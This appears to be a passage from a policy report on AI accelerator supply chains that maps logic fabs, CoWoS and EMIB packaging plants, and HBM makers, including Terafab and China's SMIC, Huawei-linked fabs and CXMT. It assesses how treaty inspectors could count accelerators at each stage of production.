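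Accounts differ on when work on Terafab started. OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk empieza a construir la fábrica de chips más grande* gives 6 August, while Dodge Construction Network, which tracks American building projects, counts it as starting in October. Musk's figure of 100 million square feet, more than five times the floor area of the world's largest building, is for the complete complex. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* says the planning documents allow up to four phases.

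Who will run the plant also remains open. In a comment on X on 3 October, Musk confirmed talks with TSMC about a partnership at Terafab, according to Jalopnik. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that he has denied TSMC would take over the plant. He wrote that his companies would build and operate it, but he did not rule out leasing parts of it to TSMC. Intel is expected to stay as a partner.

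### Test chips in 2027, volume in 2028

*Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026), a local business article, gives a target of 2027 for test chips and 2028 for the next stage. The 2027 date is plausible if the chips come from the Austin research fab, because late 2027 would be about 20 months after the ground-breaking there, close to the 22 months Rapidus took to make its first transistors.

Volume production in 2028 would come about two years after Terafab's construction began in Grimes County, whereas C.C. Wei's figures for TSMC imply three to five years. Rapidus planned to take a little over four years from ground-breaking to volume production and is already behind schedule. At Rapidus' planned pace, Terafab would reach volume production in late 2030 or early 2031.

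Terafab has some advantages over Rapidus. Tesla and SpaceX would buy its chips, so it does not need to persuade a cautious designer to leave TSMC. It can also raise far more money than Rapidus. SpaceX raised $75 billion in a public share sale in June (Hong 2026, *Everything’s bigger in Texas*), although it then reported a quarterly loss of $541 million. ASML has said that its expansion plans allow for Terafab. Construction has also started, which puts the project ahead of many announced fabs.

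However, Terafab has to master three industries at once. The existing HBM makers each spent decades making ordinary memory before making HBM. Terafab also needs thousands of trained engineers while TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all hiring in the United States. Tesla has less reason to hurry than Musk's statements suggest, because Samsung and TSMC will make its next chips anyway. Production might begin sooner if TSMC leased a building and installed a process it already runs, but then TSMC would be the declarant.

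### Planned output beside TSMC's

Rapidus plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. By comparison, an April 2026 METI paper cites press reports that TSMC might add 45,000–60,000 wafers a month at three more N2 fabs in southern Taiwan.

Terafab's long-term aim is a million wafers a month, enough for each year's chips to draw a terawatt of power. That is about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Piper Sandler estimates that Intel's 14A process needs $10 billion of equipment for 20,000 wafers a month. If Terafab spent all of the announced $16.8 billion on equipment at that rate, it could process about 34,000 wafers a month. The actual number would be lower because it also has to pay for buildings.

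| | Wafers per month | Share of TSMC's N3, N2 and A16 capacity at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, at the start | 6,000 | 1% |
| Rapidus, a year later | 25,000 | 6% |
| Terafab, first phase, upper limit | 34,000 | 8% |
| Terafab, long-term aim | 1,000,000 | 238% |

The last line is not a forecast. On the assumptions used earlier, a million leading-edge logic wafers a month would need about 240 EUV machines, more than twice what ASML hopes to make in 2028. Memory needs fewer EUV layers, so the actual number would be lower, but the equipment would still cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and even $119 billion would buy less than a quarter of it.

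By the end of 2030, Rapidus might use half of its 25,000 wafers for accelerators, and Terafab might process 20,000 accelerator wafers. Both figures are generous. If each wafer gave 70% as much computing power as one from TSMC, Rapidus would supply about 3% of the total from the three companies and Terafab about 4%. Inspectors could leave out either one and still reach 95% coverage, but not both.

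### Inspecting a campus that does everything

For a typical accelerator today, inspectors would have to match the records of at least two companies and follow shipments between countries. Terafab would put every stage on one campus, so it would add one declarant and one site, instead of the three sites that separate plants for logic, memory and packaging might have added. It would not add a host state, because the United States already is one.

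The main benefit is that inspectors could compare the stages without relying on shipping records. Suppose that in one month the logic fab declares 100,000 working dies and the memory fab declares 400,000 HBM stacks. If each accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks, that is enough for 50,000 accelerators. If only 45,000 leave the campus, the remaining 10,000 dies and 40,000 stacks should still be in a storeroom or among the rejects, where inspectors could count them.

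Inspectors could also check what leaves the plant, as American inspectors did at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At Terafab, counting accelerators as they left would reveal any that the operator had hidden by understating its yield, provided that inspectors could examine every shipment. This would work less well if Terafab bought memory from outside or sent dies elsewhere for packaging, which seems likely in the early years. If TSMC leased a building, inspectors would also need to record what passed between the two operators.

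Integration would make declarations harder to check, because one company would keep all the records. When SK Hynix sells HBM to another company, both have a record of the sale, and a false declaration by one would conflict with the other's accounts. Terafab could adjust its logic, memory and packaging figures to agree with one another. Inspectors would therefore need to make their own counts at the gate and inside the buildings.

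The owners would also use many of the chips themselves. Accelerators could go from the plant to a SpaceX data centre without a sale, so a registry would have to record every transfer, including those within a company. Musk also wants to put data centres in orbit, where no inspector could visit them. Inspectors tracking chips under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have to count the chips in these data centres before launch.

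## Where accelerators are packaged and their memory is made

A logic die becomes part of an AI accelerator only when a packaging plant joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Inspectors who count dies at TSMC's fabs therefore also have to consider the packaging plants and the memory plants. Packaging plants cost less than leading-edge fabs and need no EUV machines, so packaging seems likely to be the first stage to spread. Only three companies outside China make HBM, but they already use more campuses than TSMC does for its leading-edge fabs.

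### How CoWoS and EMIB join logic to memory

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the work. TSMC starts with a silicon wafer that carries wiring and has copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, running through it. It bonds logic dies and HBM stacks side by side onto the wafer with tiny metal bumps. It then cuts the wafer into pieces, called interposers, and mounts each piece on a substrate, which connects the package to the server. Data passes between logic and memory through the interposer's fine wiring, and power comes up through the vias.

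The interposer must be large enough to hold every chip in the package. TSMC measures its area in reticles. One reticle is 858 mm², the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one step. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticles with up to 12 HBM stacks, and plans packages of more than 14 reticles with up to 24 stacks by 2029.

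This growth makes packaging capacity hard to interpret. If large interposers use about 60% of a wafer's area, as Intel claims, a wafer provides about nine interposers of 5.5 reticles but only three or four of 14 reticles. A plant that switched from the smaller size to the larger could process twice as many wafers a month and still ship fewer accelerators, though each would be more powerful.

Intel's method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), uses small silicon bridges set into the substrate where two chips meet, instead of an interposer. Only the bridges carry the finest wiring. Intel has used EMIB in volume since 2017. The standard bridges have no vias, so power has to take a longer route around them. That route can't deliver enough current for accelerators with HBM4, the newest generation of memory. A newer version, EMIB-T, sends power straight up through the bridge. In *Intel's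 EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*, Tom's Hardware expected EMIB-T to enter production in 2026.

EMIB is also cheaper than CoWoS. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimate that EMIB costs in the low hundreds of dollars per chip, against $900–1,000 for CoWoS on a Rubin-class accelerator. At $20,000 per wafer, the two good dies in the earlier illustration cost a customer about $950, so CoWoS can cost as much as the logic it connects. The difference may grow, because TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), though it has not confirmed this.

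### What a packaging plant costs and how long it takes

Packaging plants can cost far less than a leading-edge fab, which costs roughly $30 billion. Intel announced $3.5 billion in 2021 to equip its packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, and opened the plant in January 2024. Amkor, an American company that packages chips for others, expects to spend $7 billion on two phases of a new campus in Arizona. SK Hynix, however, announced in January 2026 that it would spend 19 trillion won, about $13 billion, on a single memory-packaging plant in Cheongju.

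TSMC's budget offers another way to compare the costs of packaging and chipmaking capacity. In July, TSMC told investors that 70–80% of its 2026 capital spending would go to advanced processes and 10–20%, or about $6–13 billion, to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Industry estimates suggest that TSMC will add roughly 100,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity during 2027. If TSMC spent the whole $6–13 billion on that expansion, each monthly wafer of capacity would cost about $60,000–130,000. Piper Sandler's estimate for Intel's 14A process works out to $500,000 of equipment per monthly wafer.

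The difference per accelerator is smaller than those figures suggest, because a CoWoS wafer holds about nine large packages, while a logic wafer in the earlier illustration supplied enough good dies for 21 accelerators. Packaging capacity for each accelerator would cost roughly 30–60% as much as logic capacity. The calculation is crude because TSMC's budget and its new capacity do not cover exactly the same period.

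An interposer's wiring is coarser than a modern processor's, so a packaging plant can use older lithography machines. The wait for equipment is also shorter. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a wait of at least seven to nine months for packaging tools, which is much less than the wait for an EUV machine.

TSMC can expand packaging capacity quickly if a building already exists. In August 2024 it bought a disused LCD factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux. Tom's Hardware expects the plant, now called AP8, to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, compared with about 35,000 for all of TSMC at the end of 2024. Inspectors looking for future packaging plants would therefore have to consider large industrial buildings that have never been used to make chips.

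New buildings take longer. Amkor broke ground in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to start production in early 2028, a little over two years later. Wei's figures imply three to five years for a TSMC fab.

### The packaging sites

TSMC runs 11 advanced packaging plants in six Taiwanese towns. Not all of them make CoWoS packages, because some specialise in SoIC, which stacks logic dies directly on top of one another. Nvidia plans to use SoIC in its later Feynman generation.

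| Operator | Site | Status | Capacity and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tainan: AP2 (three plants), AP8 | In production, AP8 expanding | AP8: over 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month expected by late 2026 |
| TSMC | Chiayi: AP7 | In production, expanding | One phase may add 12,000 SoIC wafers a month |
| TSMC | Zhunan: AP6 (three plants) | In production, expanding | Could approach 10,000 SoIC wafers a month |
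| TSMC | Taichung: AP5 | In production, expanding | No site estimate |
| TSMC | Hsinchu: AP1; Longtan: AP3 | In production | No site estimate |
| TSMC | Phoenix: two plants | First under construction, second announced | Planned: CoWoS before 2029 |
| Intel | Rio Rancho, New Mexico | In production | Achieved: 2024 |
| Intel | Penang, Malaysia | Nearly complete in late 2025 | No firm date |
| ASE and SPIL | Central and southern Taiwan | In production | No site estimate |
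| SPIL | Arizona | Announced | No date |
| Amkor | Incheon, South Korea | In production | No site estimate |
| Amkor | Peoria, Arizona | Under construction | Planned: building complete mid-2027, production early 2028 |

TSMC has no packaging plant in operation outside Taiwan, so it flies wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. In April, Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, said that TSMC had begun work on a packaging plant in Arizona and aimed to have CoWoS there before 2029, according to 정's *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*. 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* says that TSMC will wait until three Arizona fabs are in production before packaging chips there, and that local packaging would then avoid a tariff of at least 15% on chips returning from Taiwan.

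The plan may still change. In October, Wei said TSMC was evaluating plans for packaging capacity in the United States and discussing specifications with customers, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). The first Phoenix plant will probably open, but its size is undecided.

ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor are contract packagers. TSMC can do the first half of CoWoS itself, bonding chips to the interposer wafer, and send the cut pieces to a contractor for mounting on substrates. 聯合新聞網 expects Amkor and SPIL to build lines for this second half in Arizona, so that TSMC can use more of its own space for the first. Contractors can also do both halves. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 accelerators for China when Washington seemed likely to grant export licences.

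GlobalFoundries agreed in October to supply TSMC with interposers under a five-year contract worth $2 billion, and plans to increase production in the first half of 2028. *台積電法說會將登場！先進封裝供需、投資海外佈局受矚目* (黃靖文, 2026) names the plant as Fab 8 in New York state. GlobalFoundries gave up leading-edge chipmaking in 2018, so its return to the AI supply chain shows how much easier interposers are to make than logic chips. An agreement would have to specify whether a plant that makes only interposers counts as a packaging site. Excluding such plants would do little harm if inspectors counted the interposers when they arrived at TSMC.

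### How much capacity TSMC and Intel will have

TSMC says its CoWoS capacity will grow 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, a nineteenfold increase, but the monthly wafer figures come from analysts and the press.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, CoWoS wafers a month | 106,000–130,000 | 200,000–227,000 | 260,000 |
| Intel, EMIB-T in equivalent wafers a month | No estimate | 15,000–20,000 | 40,000–45,000 |
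| **Intel's share of the two** | – | **6–9%** | **13–15%** |

The low figure for 2026 and the high figure for 2027 are industry estimates cited by TrendForce, according to Tom's Hardware. Chen attributes the 200,000 figure to market talk. TecnoAndroid takes the remaining figures from the Taiwanese press, whose analysts converted Intel's capacity into CoWoS wafers for comparison. The figures for Intel are more speculative because EMIB-T is only now entering production.

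The table also leaves out ASE, SPIL and Amkor, which do not report their CoWoS capacity in wafers a month. Including them would reduce TSMC's share further, though part of their work is finishing packages that TSMC started.

If Intel filled the capacity that analysts expect, TSMC's share of packaging would fall below 95% in 2027, even without counting the contractors, and inspectors who visited only TSMC's packaging plants would miss too many accelerators. In the modest case for logic, TSMC still has about 96% of the computing power in 2030.

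### Microsoft's choice of EMIB

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) and Intel announced that Microsoft would use EMIB for chips it designs for its own data centres. Microsoft is the first company to say publicly that it will use EMIB, but it may not be the first outside user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. The companies named no chip, volume or delivery date.

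Microsoft's Maia accelerators are the obvious candidates for Intel's EMIB packaging. The next one, Maia 300, combines separate dies for computing, memory and communication with eight HBM4 stacks, and Microsoft plans to deploy it in 2027. TSMC will make the computing dies on N2P, a version of N2, according to Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft will EMIB von Intel Foundry verwenden*. If Maia 300 did use EMIB, TSMC would make its logic, a memory maker would supply its HBM and Intel would package it.

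Other large designers may already have gone further without announcing it. SemiAnalysis reported in March that Amazon and Google were adopting EMIB, to different degrees, for Trainium and the TPU. Intel's finance chief said this spring that the company was close to signing packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year. Intel's foundry earned only $307 million from outside customers in 2025, so even one such deal would be a large change.

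TSMC has reason to tolerate this competition. When an analyst asked about EMIB-T in July, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed an alternative. Most of TSMC's revenue comes from wafers, and customers can buy more of them if they find packaging elsewhere. TSMC does lose wafer sales when a customer has Intel or Samsung make its logic chips.

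### Where the three HBM makers produce

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in two main steps, often on different campuses. A memory fab first makes dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with vias through them. Another plant then thins the dies and stacks eight, twelve or more of them on a base die. The finished stacks go to TSMC or Intel for packaging.

The status and dates below come from announcements and press reports published between 2024 and early 2026. The memory shortage gives all three companies a reason to speed up.

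| Maker | Site | Work | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Icheon, South Korea | Dies, stacking | In production | Achieved |
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, South Korea | Dies, stacking | In production, expanding | New die fab planned for 2026, packaging plant for end of 2027 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, South Korea | Dies | Under construction | First fab planned for 2027 |
| SK Hynix | West Lafayette, Indiana | Stacking | Announced | Planned: second half of 2028 |
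| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Dies | In production, expanding | Next fab planned for 2028 |
| Samsung | Hwaseong, South Korea | Dies | In production | Achieved |
| Samsung | Cheonan, South Korea | Stacking | In production, expanding | Expansion planned by end of 2027 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | Dies | In production, expanding | New HBM fab reported for about 2028 |
| Micron | Taichung, Taiwan | Dies, stacking | In production | Achieved |
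| Micron | Singapore | Stacking | Under construction | Start planned for 2026, larger output in 2027 |
| Micron | Boise, Idaho | Dies | Under construction | First wafers planned for mid-2027 |
| Micron | Clay, New York | Dies | Under construction | Planned: about 2030 |

Seven of these sites, in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, already make HBM or its dies. If the companies keep to their plans and use the new fabs for HBM, there will be 11 sites by the end of 2028, including the first in Singapore and the United States. There will still be three makers, and each supplies far more than 5% of the world's HBM, so inspectors could not leave any of them out.

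HBM is a small part of the DRAM industry, which makes it harder to keep a list of HBM sites complete. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand, so HBM demand must be about 9% of all DRAM, measured in bits. Each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, so HBM uses roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers. Makers could redirect some of the other three-quarters to HBM, although they would also need more stacking equipment.

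Memory makers may now have an incentive to shift capacity from HBM to ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis found in March that the shortage had pushed margins on ordinary memory close to or above those on contracted HBM. A fab could switch from HBM to ordinary DRAM one year and back the next. An agreement that listed only the fabs making HBM when it was signed would miss these changes, so it would be more useful to list every plant of the three companies that could make HBM dies.

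### Whether packaging spreads before logic

The table compares the three stages outside China. It counts each town once per operator and leaves out interposer suppliers and plants that make accelerators only in very small volumes. The upper figures for logic in 2028 apply if Samsung makes some data-centre chips at Taylor.

| | Logic | Packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers, late 2026 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
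| Makers, end of 2028 | 1–2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sites, late 2026 | 4 | About 10 | 7–8 |
| Sites, end of 2028 | 6–7 | About 13 | About 11 |
| Host states, late 2026 | 2 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Host states, end of 2028 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The packaging counts are the least certain because contractors can convert lines for CoWoS work without announcing it. Some campuses also appear in more than one column. For example, TSMC has fabs and packaging plants in both Hsinchu and Tainan, and whether the fabs and packaging plants in each city count as one site depends on how the drafters define a campus's boundaries.

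Packaging is the first stage of production to spread to more companies. Four operators can already package accelerators, and designers can use a new one while still buying their logic from TSMC. Designers must then redesign the package, but that is less work than laying out a large die again for another foundry's process. Packaging contractors don't need EUV machines or a new generation of transistors.

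The claim has so far been geographically wrong for TSMC. Its Arizona fab has made logic chips since late 2024, but TSMC does not plan to package there until shortly before 2029. American subsidies and tariffs brought the fab to Phoenix, but sending the wafers back to Taiwan was simpler than duplicating the fast-growing packaging operation there. Amkor, a contractor, will probably open a packaging plant in Arizona before TSMC, the market leader, does.

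How far packaging disperses will depend on how long TSMC stays short of capacity. CNAS identifies packaging as the main constraint on AI chips in 2023. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and wafers as the tighter constraint, and argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its N3 wafers could fill. Wei's remark in July suggests that packaging had become a serious constraint again, and TSMC still could not meet demand in October.

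If TSMC reaches 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, some customers may return to it. Wei said in October that CoWoS was still customers' first choice, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But EMIB would still be cheaper, and designers that had already built products around it would have less reason to switch back. A TSMC share of around 85% in 2028, with several smaller packagers, seems more likely than a return to near-monopoly or an even split.

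### Relying on the stage with the fewest sites

A complete count at any one stage would give an upper bound on the number of accelerators, because every accelerator needs logic, memory and a package. Logic is made at the fewest sites, so inspectors could station permanent teams at TSMC's four leading-edge campuses and rely on records and occasional visits elsewhere. By 2028 this would mean permanent teams at six or seven sites instead of up to about 30.

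This arrangement could still work if packaging were somewhat dispersed. Suppose TSMC's fabs produce a million good accelerator dies in a month, and its own packaging plants receive 860,000 of them. Even if inspectors had not found every packaging plant beforehand, they would know that 140,000 dies had gone elsewhere and could ask Intel, Amkor and ASE to account for them.

Counting dies at a fab is unreliable because the operator can report working dies as failures. Counts at the packaging stage are much more reliable. TSMC claims a yield above 98% for its 5.5-reticle packages, so a plant that starts 100,000 of them should reject no more than about 2,000. An operator that claimed 7,000 rejects would have to show inspectors another 5,000 ruined packages, each with its logic dies and HBM stacks still attached. Inspectors could examine those by hand, but they could hardly do the same with the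 failed dies from a large fab.

Test records could provide a further check. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the generation before it, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. A plant that secretly packaged extra accelerators would need many more hours on its test machines or have to ship chips without knowing whether they worked.

Inspectors who watched only TSMC's fabs would miss any logic dies made at an undeclared fab. Packaging and HBM records might reveal such a fab if it depended on Amkor or SK Hynix, but not if the same country made the logic, made the HBM and did the packaging. China is trying to do this, with CXMT as its main prospective HBM maker. HBM records would also miss chips that don't use HBM, such as Groq's. The plan therefore works best when every state with a leading-edge fab has joined, and inspectors would still need some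 access to packaging and HBM plants to check the logic count.

The reporting form would also have to work as packaging methods change. TSMC is developing a method that uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, and Rapidus has made a prototype of the same kind. A form that counted CoWoS wafers per month would miss both, but dies received, HBM stacks used and finished accelerators shipped could be counted whether the packaging used CoWoS, EMIB or panels.

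## China's AI chip production: SMIC, Huawei-linked fabs and CXMT

Chinese companies are trying to make every part of an AI accelerator inside China because American export controls keep them from buying the best chips and the machines that make them. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest foundry, makes logic dies. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is starting to make HBM. Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, appears to be building fabs through companies that do not carry its name. China's output is still small compared with Nvidia's, but outsiders know far less about these plants than about TSMC's.

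### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC prints its finest layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nm, about fourteen times that of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A single DUV exposure cannot place lines as close together as a 7 nm process needs, so SMIC splits the pattern for one layer among several masks and prints them in turn, etching the wafer between exposures. Engineers can also coat the sides of each printed line and then remove the line, leaving two thinner ones. The industry calls these methods multi-patterning. TSMC made 7 nm chips at scale this way before it adopted EUV, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes.

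The drawback is that DUV needs more steps, and each one can add defects. Suppose a process has 20 fine layers, and that EUV prints each in one pass while DUV needs three. The DUV fab makes 40 extra passes, each with its own coating, exposure and etching. If every extra pass adds 0.003 defects per square centimetre, the total rises from 0.1 to 0.22. By the yield formula used earlier, the share of 4 cm² dies without defects falls from 67% to 41%.

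Extra steps also take time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for similar nodes. This delay would complicate inspection while production is growing. If SMIC doubled its monthly wafer starts over eight months, the accelerators shipped at the end would come from half as many wafers as the fab was then starting. An inspector who compared that month's shipments with that month's wafer starts would calculate half the real yield.

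SMIC's newest process in mass production is N+3. The press sometimes calls it a 5 nm process, but *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) places it in the 7 nm class, based on a teardown of Huawei's latest phone chip. Epoch AI puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the N3 version that TSMC uses for Rubin. The next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it in the Ascend 970, planned for late 2028.

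Huawei has adapted its designs to SMIC's yields. The Ascend 910C, its main accelerator of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, its main new accelerator for 2026, has two of about 400 mm². Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC's yield on Ascend dies had risen from 20% to 40% by early 2025. If 40% of the larger dies work, the yield formula implies that about 58% of the smaller ones would. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so working dies per wafer would rise from about 32 to 82. Each 950 is rated as less powerful than a 910C, so computing power per wafer would rise by only about two-thirds.

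### SMIC's sites and capacity

SMIC makes advanced chips in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Outside estimates of China's advanced chip production differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, figures they call conservative. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the whole country's output at less than 20,000 wafers a month in February, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

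The figures may differ partly because one reflects the capacity SMIC has installed and the other the wafers it actually produces. Tom's Hardware leans towards the lower figure because the investment bank UBS estimates that China can process only 30,000–50,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and below, and 7 nm lines can make up only part of that.

Nikkei's sources say Chinese chipmakers want to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. The second target is larger than the 420,000 a month that TSMC's plans imply for N3, N2 and A16 at the end of 2028. SMIC already has trouble equipping its lines. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said early in 2026 that the company had bought some key machines in advance but might not have the supporting equipment to turn them into production lines that year.

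SMIC's financial results show strong demand but reveal little about its accelerator production. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that its fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and that it has been raising prices. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. Zhao credited demand for AI-related chips, but these are power, memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. SMIC can make such chips on older processes.

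### Fabs that Huawei may control

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) give the most detailed public account of Huawei's fabs in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. They describe a group of companies that they believe Huawei controls with state support. One of these, PengXinWei, is building advanced logic lines in Shenzhen and is on the US entity list, so suppliers need a licence to serve it. Pengjin, a start-up that makes a different kind of chip and was not on the list, was building a cleanroom across the street. Pensun, also unlisted, had a new fab beside SMIC's in Shenzhen. Another member, SwaySure, makes memory.

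The evidence on the network of Huawei-linked fabs consists of satellite images, company records and equipment sales. Patel and his co-authors estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The buildings exist, and spending on that scale is hard to hide from toolmakers, but Huawei's control is inferred from an ownership chart that even its compilers treat as incomplete.

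Later reports describe a larger network but don't settle who owns it. Amir (2026), in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?*, relays claims, which Huawei denies, that the company effectively controls at least 11 fabs through state-owned fronts. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, reports that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government plan a large memory fab in Shenzhen. The AZB's *Huawei DRAM*, a weaker source, puts the fab's initial capacity at 140,000 wafers a month and says the project is still being planned.

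It is also unclear what the logic fabs can make. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues relayed reports that Huawei's fabs could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. There is no public sign that this has happened. In February, Tom's Hardware reported that PengXinWei and another Huawei-linked company, Dongguan Guangmao, were still building pilot lines and development capacity, some of it for nodes more advanced than 10 nm. In August, James still called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. The fabs may be producing more than is publicly known, but the evidence so far supports counting them as sites under development.

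Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is also moving towards advanced logic. Nikkei lists it among the companies aiming to make 7 nm or even 5 nm chips. For now it is expanding production at 22 and 28 nm, with technical help from Huawei.

### CXMT's first HBM

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its main site is in Hefei, and it is expanding in Beijing and Shanghai, where it was setting up subsidiaries to package HBM in 2025. CXMT had capacity for about 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025, and the Russian technology site iXBT expects that to reach about 350,000 by the end of 2026.

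HBM is still a small part of CXMT's production. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimates, which put the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

CXMT began risk production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, in the second half of 2026. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the accelerator designer Cambricon are testing samples and could use the memory in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. In October, two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that only 20–30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's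 older HBM3.

Companies would not normally start production with yields this low, but CXMT is going ahead because Chinese accelerator designers are desperate for memory. Its yields should improve quickly as it processes more wafers. If they rose from 25% to 70%, its HBM output would almost triple without new buildings, new machines or more wafer starts. Inspectors would need to count finished stacks to detect the increase.

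XMC, a memory maker in Wuhan, is also beginning to produce HBM. Epoch AI assumes it makes a tenth as much as CXMT. SwaySure and the Fujian DRAM maker JHICC could start making HBM by 2030.

### Chinese packaging

China is strong in chip packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese contractors such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. JCET and Tongfu are now adding equipment to stack HBM dies for CXMT. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own dies, so a Chinese HBM stack may pass through more companies than theirs before it reaches an accelerator.

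Huawei's plans depend heavily on these contractors. It wants the Ascend 970 to have four times the computing power of the 950, and SMIC's next process will provide only a small part of the gain. The rest has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to start stacking the logic dies of its accelerators on top of one another in about 2030, a method it calls LogicFolding. This would change the number of dies per accelerator, and inspectors would need the new number for each design to convert a count of dies into a count of accelerators.

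The table lists the Chinese companies and their reported sites. The dates are the companies' or their sources' plans unless marked as achieved.

| Company | Location | Work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen | 7 nm-class logic | In production (achieved), expanding |
| Hua Hong | Shanghai | Logic | Expanding at 22–28 nm; 7 nm is a reported aim |
| PengXinWei | Shenzhen | Advanced logic | Pilot lines reported, no confirmed volume |
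| Dongguan Guangmao | Dongguan | Advanced logic | Pilot lines reported, no confirmed volume |
| CXMT | Hefei, Beijing, Shanghai | DRAM, HBM | HBM3E in risk production (achieved); limited output planned by end of 2026, mass production possible in 2027 |
| XMC | Wuhan | HBM | Starting to increase output |
| SwaySure | Shenzhen | DRAM | New fab with Huawei reported, at planning stage |
| JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Several cities | Packaging | In production; JCET and Tongfu adding HBM stacking |

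### How many accelerators China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Patel and colleagues put 2025 production at 805,000 and rejected a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that Bloomberg's sources described a smaller plan, to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number in 2025.

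The table converts these numbers to H100-equivalents so they can be compared. Under Epoch AI's method, an Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100, and Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8. Except for 880,000 and 1 million, which are Epoch AI's figures, the conversions are rough calculations from these ratios.

| Year | Estimate | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
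| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, all Ascends | 805,000 | 580,000 |
| 2025 | Bloomberg's sources, 910C only | 300,000 | 240,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, all Ascends | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |
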